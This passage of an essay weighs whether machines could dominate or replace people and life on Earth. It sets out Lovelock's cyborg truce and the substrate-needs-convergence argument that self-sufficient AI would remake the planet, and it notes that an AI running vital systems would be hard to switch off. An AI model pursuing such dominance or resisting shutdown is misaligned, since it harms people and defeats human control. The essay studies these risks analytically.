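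Coercion may fail because forced workers can work slowly, hide what they know or damage equipment, and chip-making offers many chances for sabotage that would be hard to trace. Heninger also doubts that an AI could get everyone it needed to cooperate. AI's dependence on people therefore makes dominance harder but doesn't rule it out. This protection would end once machines could do the remaining work. Cotra thinks that is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee expects it to take several decades.

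### Lovelock's truce

Lovelock thought that machines would have a reason to protect life even after they could design and build themselves. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he called these machines cyborgs, by which he meant self-sufficient beings made of engineered materials, not people with machine parts. He expected them to think thousands of times faster than people and to see people much as people see plants. But he thought they would avoid war with the living world because machines and people would both need it to keep the Earth cool.

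In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock explains that living things keep the Earth much cooler than it would otherwise be by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Tiny sea organisms lock some of it into shells that eventually become chalk and limestone. He put the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average temperature of 47°C, compared with Earth's average of about 15°C today. Chips can lose heat to air hotter than 47°C, but he feared that the warming would continue past that point. A warmer ocean puts more water vapour into the air, the vapour traps more heat, and the Earth might end up like Venus.

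He thought it very unlikely that the Earth's whole surface would reach 47°C in the imaginable future. He was more immediately worried that a large asteroid impact or eruption could disable the organisms that cool an already warm Earth. That risk would give machines a reason to look after those organisms now, before the Sun grows much brighter.

But this reason applies more clearly to plankton and forests than to people. In *James Lovelock*, a 2019 Science Focus interview, Lovelock said that people contribute intelligence rather than metabolism. Machines thousands of times cleverer than people would hardly need that contribution. He also said that plants must remain because something has to turn sunlight into energy and food, but machines don't eat and can use solar panels.

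Life also doesn't always keep the Earth habitable. Richards and colleagues mention the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, which changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this was one cause of a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species. A machine civilisation might therefore want a cooling system it could control.

Lovelock himself suggested that machines could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight. To cancel the Sun's next 1% of brightening, a shade between the Earth and the Sun would need an area of roughly two million square kilometres, about the size of Mexico. The Sun takes a hundred million years to brighten that much, so adding three football pitches of shade a year would be enough if none of it wore out. If each piece lasted a century, the machines would eventually have to replace 20,000 square kilometres a year. That would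 be a huge task, but a civilisation that could replace all its own chips might manage it.

James Lovelock expected machines to preserve living things for their cooling effect and probably to use other methods of cooling as well, according to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*. If the other methods worked well enough, the machines would no longer need life for cooling. Life can't provide that cooling indefinitely anyway, because carbon dioxide will eventually fall too low for plants to grow.

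Machines could also leave the Earth. Lovelock told Science Focus that nowhere else in the solar system would be better, but that is much truer for organisms than for chips, which can work in a vacuum. People might benefit too if the machines left and no longer wanted the Earth's resources, but the machines would then have no reason to keep the planet cool.

Lovelock didn't expect the truce to last. Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* reports Lovelock's suggestion that machines might one day replace plants with electronic equivalents, such as trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Without green plants, oxygen levels would fall. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote. He thought the age of the machines might then last about a billion years, until the Sun made the Earth too hot even for them. His theory gives people some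 hope of surviving the arrival of powerful machines, but predicts that the machines will outlast them.

### Could machines' needs destroy life?

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, draw almost the opposite conclusion from machines' physical needs. They argue that a self-sufficient machine population would gradually remake the Earth to suit itself and kill everything else. *Substrate Needs Convergence* presents this as a theory about the long term and concludes that the only safe choice is not to build AGI. A substrate is the material a system is made of, such as silicon and metal for a computer or living cells for a person.

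The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hardware wears out, so self-sufficient AI has to keep making replacement parts.
2. The parts and programs vary, and each has many effects on its surroundings.
3. Those whose effects help them to survive and multiply become more common.
4. Making and running hardware suits conditions that differ from those organisms need.
5. No control system can detect and correct all of these effects.
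6. The environment therefore shifts towards what machines need, until organisms can no longer survive.

Landry and Ellen's argument doesn't require an AI that wants to harm anyone. It rests on natural selection, which favours whatever spreads, regardless of anyone's goals. This differs from AI researchers' frequent worry that an AI will seek computers and energy because they help with almost any goal. Landry and Ellen think even an AI that wanted to protect life would eventually fail. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among machines would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years.

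Human history gives the argument some support. Farmers didn't set out to cause extinctions, but farming now takes up almost half of the world's habitable land and has destroyed the habitats of many species. Machines wouldn't need oxygen, fresh water or soil themselves, so they might damage these without much harm to themselves. Servers even seem to last longer in dry nitrogen than in air.

However, different needs don't always lead to conflict. A furnace for purifying silicon is extremely hot inside, but people work next to it. Chip factories likewise clean only the air inside the building. Machines that needed dry, airless surroundings could find them in space without changing the Earth. The danger would come mainly from waste heat, pollution and land use, which all increase with the size of the industry.

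Critics also reply that a powerful enough AI that cared about life would see the danger and prevent it. It could approve each new design centrally, limit how many machines anyone built, and destroy any that broke the rules. Landry and Ellen answer that nothing can monitor every effect of such a complicated system. But the AI would need to catch only the changes that threatened life, in time to reverse them.

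Some of those changes would be easy to notice. To remove half the oxygen from the air in 500 years, machines would have to use about 1.2 trillion tonnes a year, some 30 times as much as burning fossil fuels uses now. Instruments already measure much smaller changes. Other dangers are harder to notice. Companies made chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, for over 40 years before chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, early enough that the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

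Selection also requires differences that pass from one generation to the next. Error correction can prevent almost all accidental changes to a stored program, so a population of identical AIs would evolve much less readily than bacteria. Error correction wouldn't stop evolution completely, because the AIs could learn different things, design new hardware or compete with one another. The argument is therefore more worrying when there are many competing AIs than when there is a single well-run system.

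Another objection is that AI could move to biological hardware, which would need the same conditions as other organisms. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen replies that something with the structure of living tissue at every level would no longer be artificial, and probably wouldn't keep the AI's general abilities. If the hardware used standard parts, he thinks the original argument would still apply. But whether people would call a system artificial doesn't affect whether it could live alongside them.

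Landry and Ellen have identified a real danger, especially if companies or AIs compete to expand as fast as they can. But to prove their claim that coexistence is impossible in principle, they would have to show more than that control can never be complete. They would also have to show that some of the uncontrolled effects would be lethal, and that nobody could reverse them in time.

### Machines beyond the Earth

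Some astronomers expect machines to predominate elsewhere in the universe, whatever happens on Earth. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, argued in 2003 that many civilisations are probably far older than ours. Culture changes much faster than biology, and Dick assumed that a civilisation able to improve its intelligence would do so. He concluded that most old civilisations would have moved from brains to machines, and called the result a postbiological universe.

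Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, has reached a similar conclusion from the difficulty of living in space. Machines need no air, might prefer zero gravity, and could survive journeys longer than a human life. He thinks human-like intelligence may be a brief stage between simple life and a much longer age of machines. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for signs of alien intelligence, told Powell that most of the advanced intelligence in the universe is probably synthetic.

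Nobody has detected a machine civilisation, so these predictions have no direct evidence. In the Nautilus extract, Lovelock argued that if other intelligent beings had built AI, it would by now have spread widely enough for astronomers to see it. He concluded that people are alone in the universe. The lack of detections could also mean that machine civilisations break down, don't spread or are hard to see, so it can't show whether machines are durable.

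Machines could dominate in space and still leave the Earth to living things. Less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so a civilisation of solar-powered machines could become far richer than humanity without using any of the light that falls here. But such a civilisation would be hard for anyone on Earth to resist, because people couldn't switch it off and a blackout or a dark sky on Earth would hardly affect it.

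### When people depend on AI

People may come to depend on AI as much as AI now depends on them. Failures of ordinary software give some idea of what an AI failure would do. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The hardware was undamaged, but technicians had to fix many of the machines one at a time.

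Relying on AI can also weaken the skills that people would need without it. A 2025 study in Poland, led by Krzysztof Budzyń, followed doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Without it, they found growths called adenomas in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before they started using AI. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the difference.

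*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be central to national AI strategy as advanced AI and autonomous agents become part of economic and technical systems. This advice matters for dominance as well as safety. If AI ran the power grid, hospitals and food deliveries, a solar storm that stopped it would hurt people too, so m and r would fall together. People would also find it much harder to switch off an AI they no longer trusted, because that could kill many people.

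Hardware failure would give people little advantage unless they could manage without the AI for a while. They would need manual controls, stores of food and fuel, and enough workers who still practised the jobs the AI normally did.
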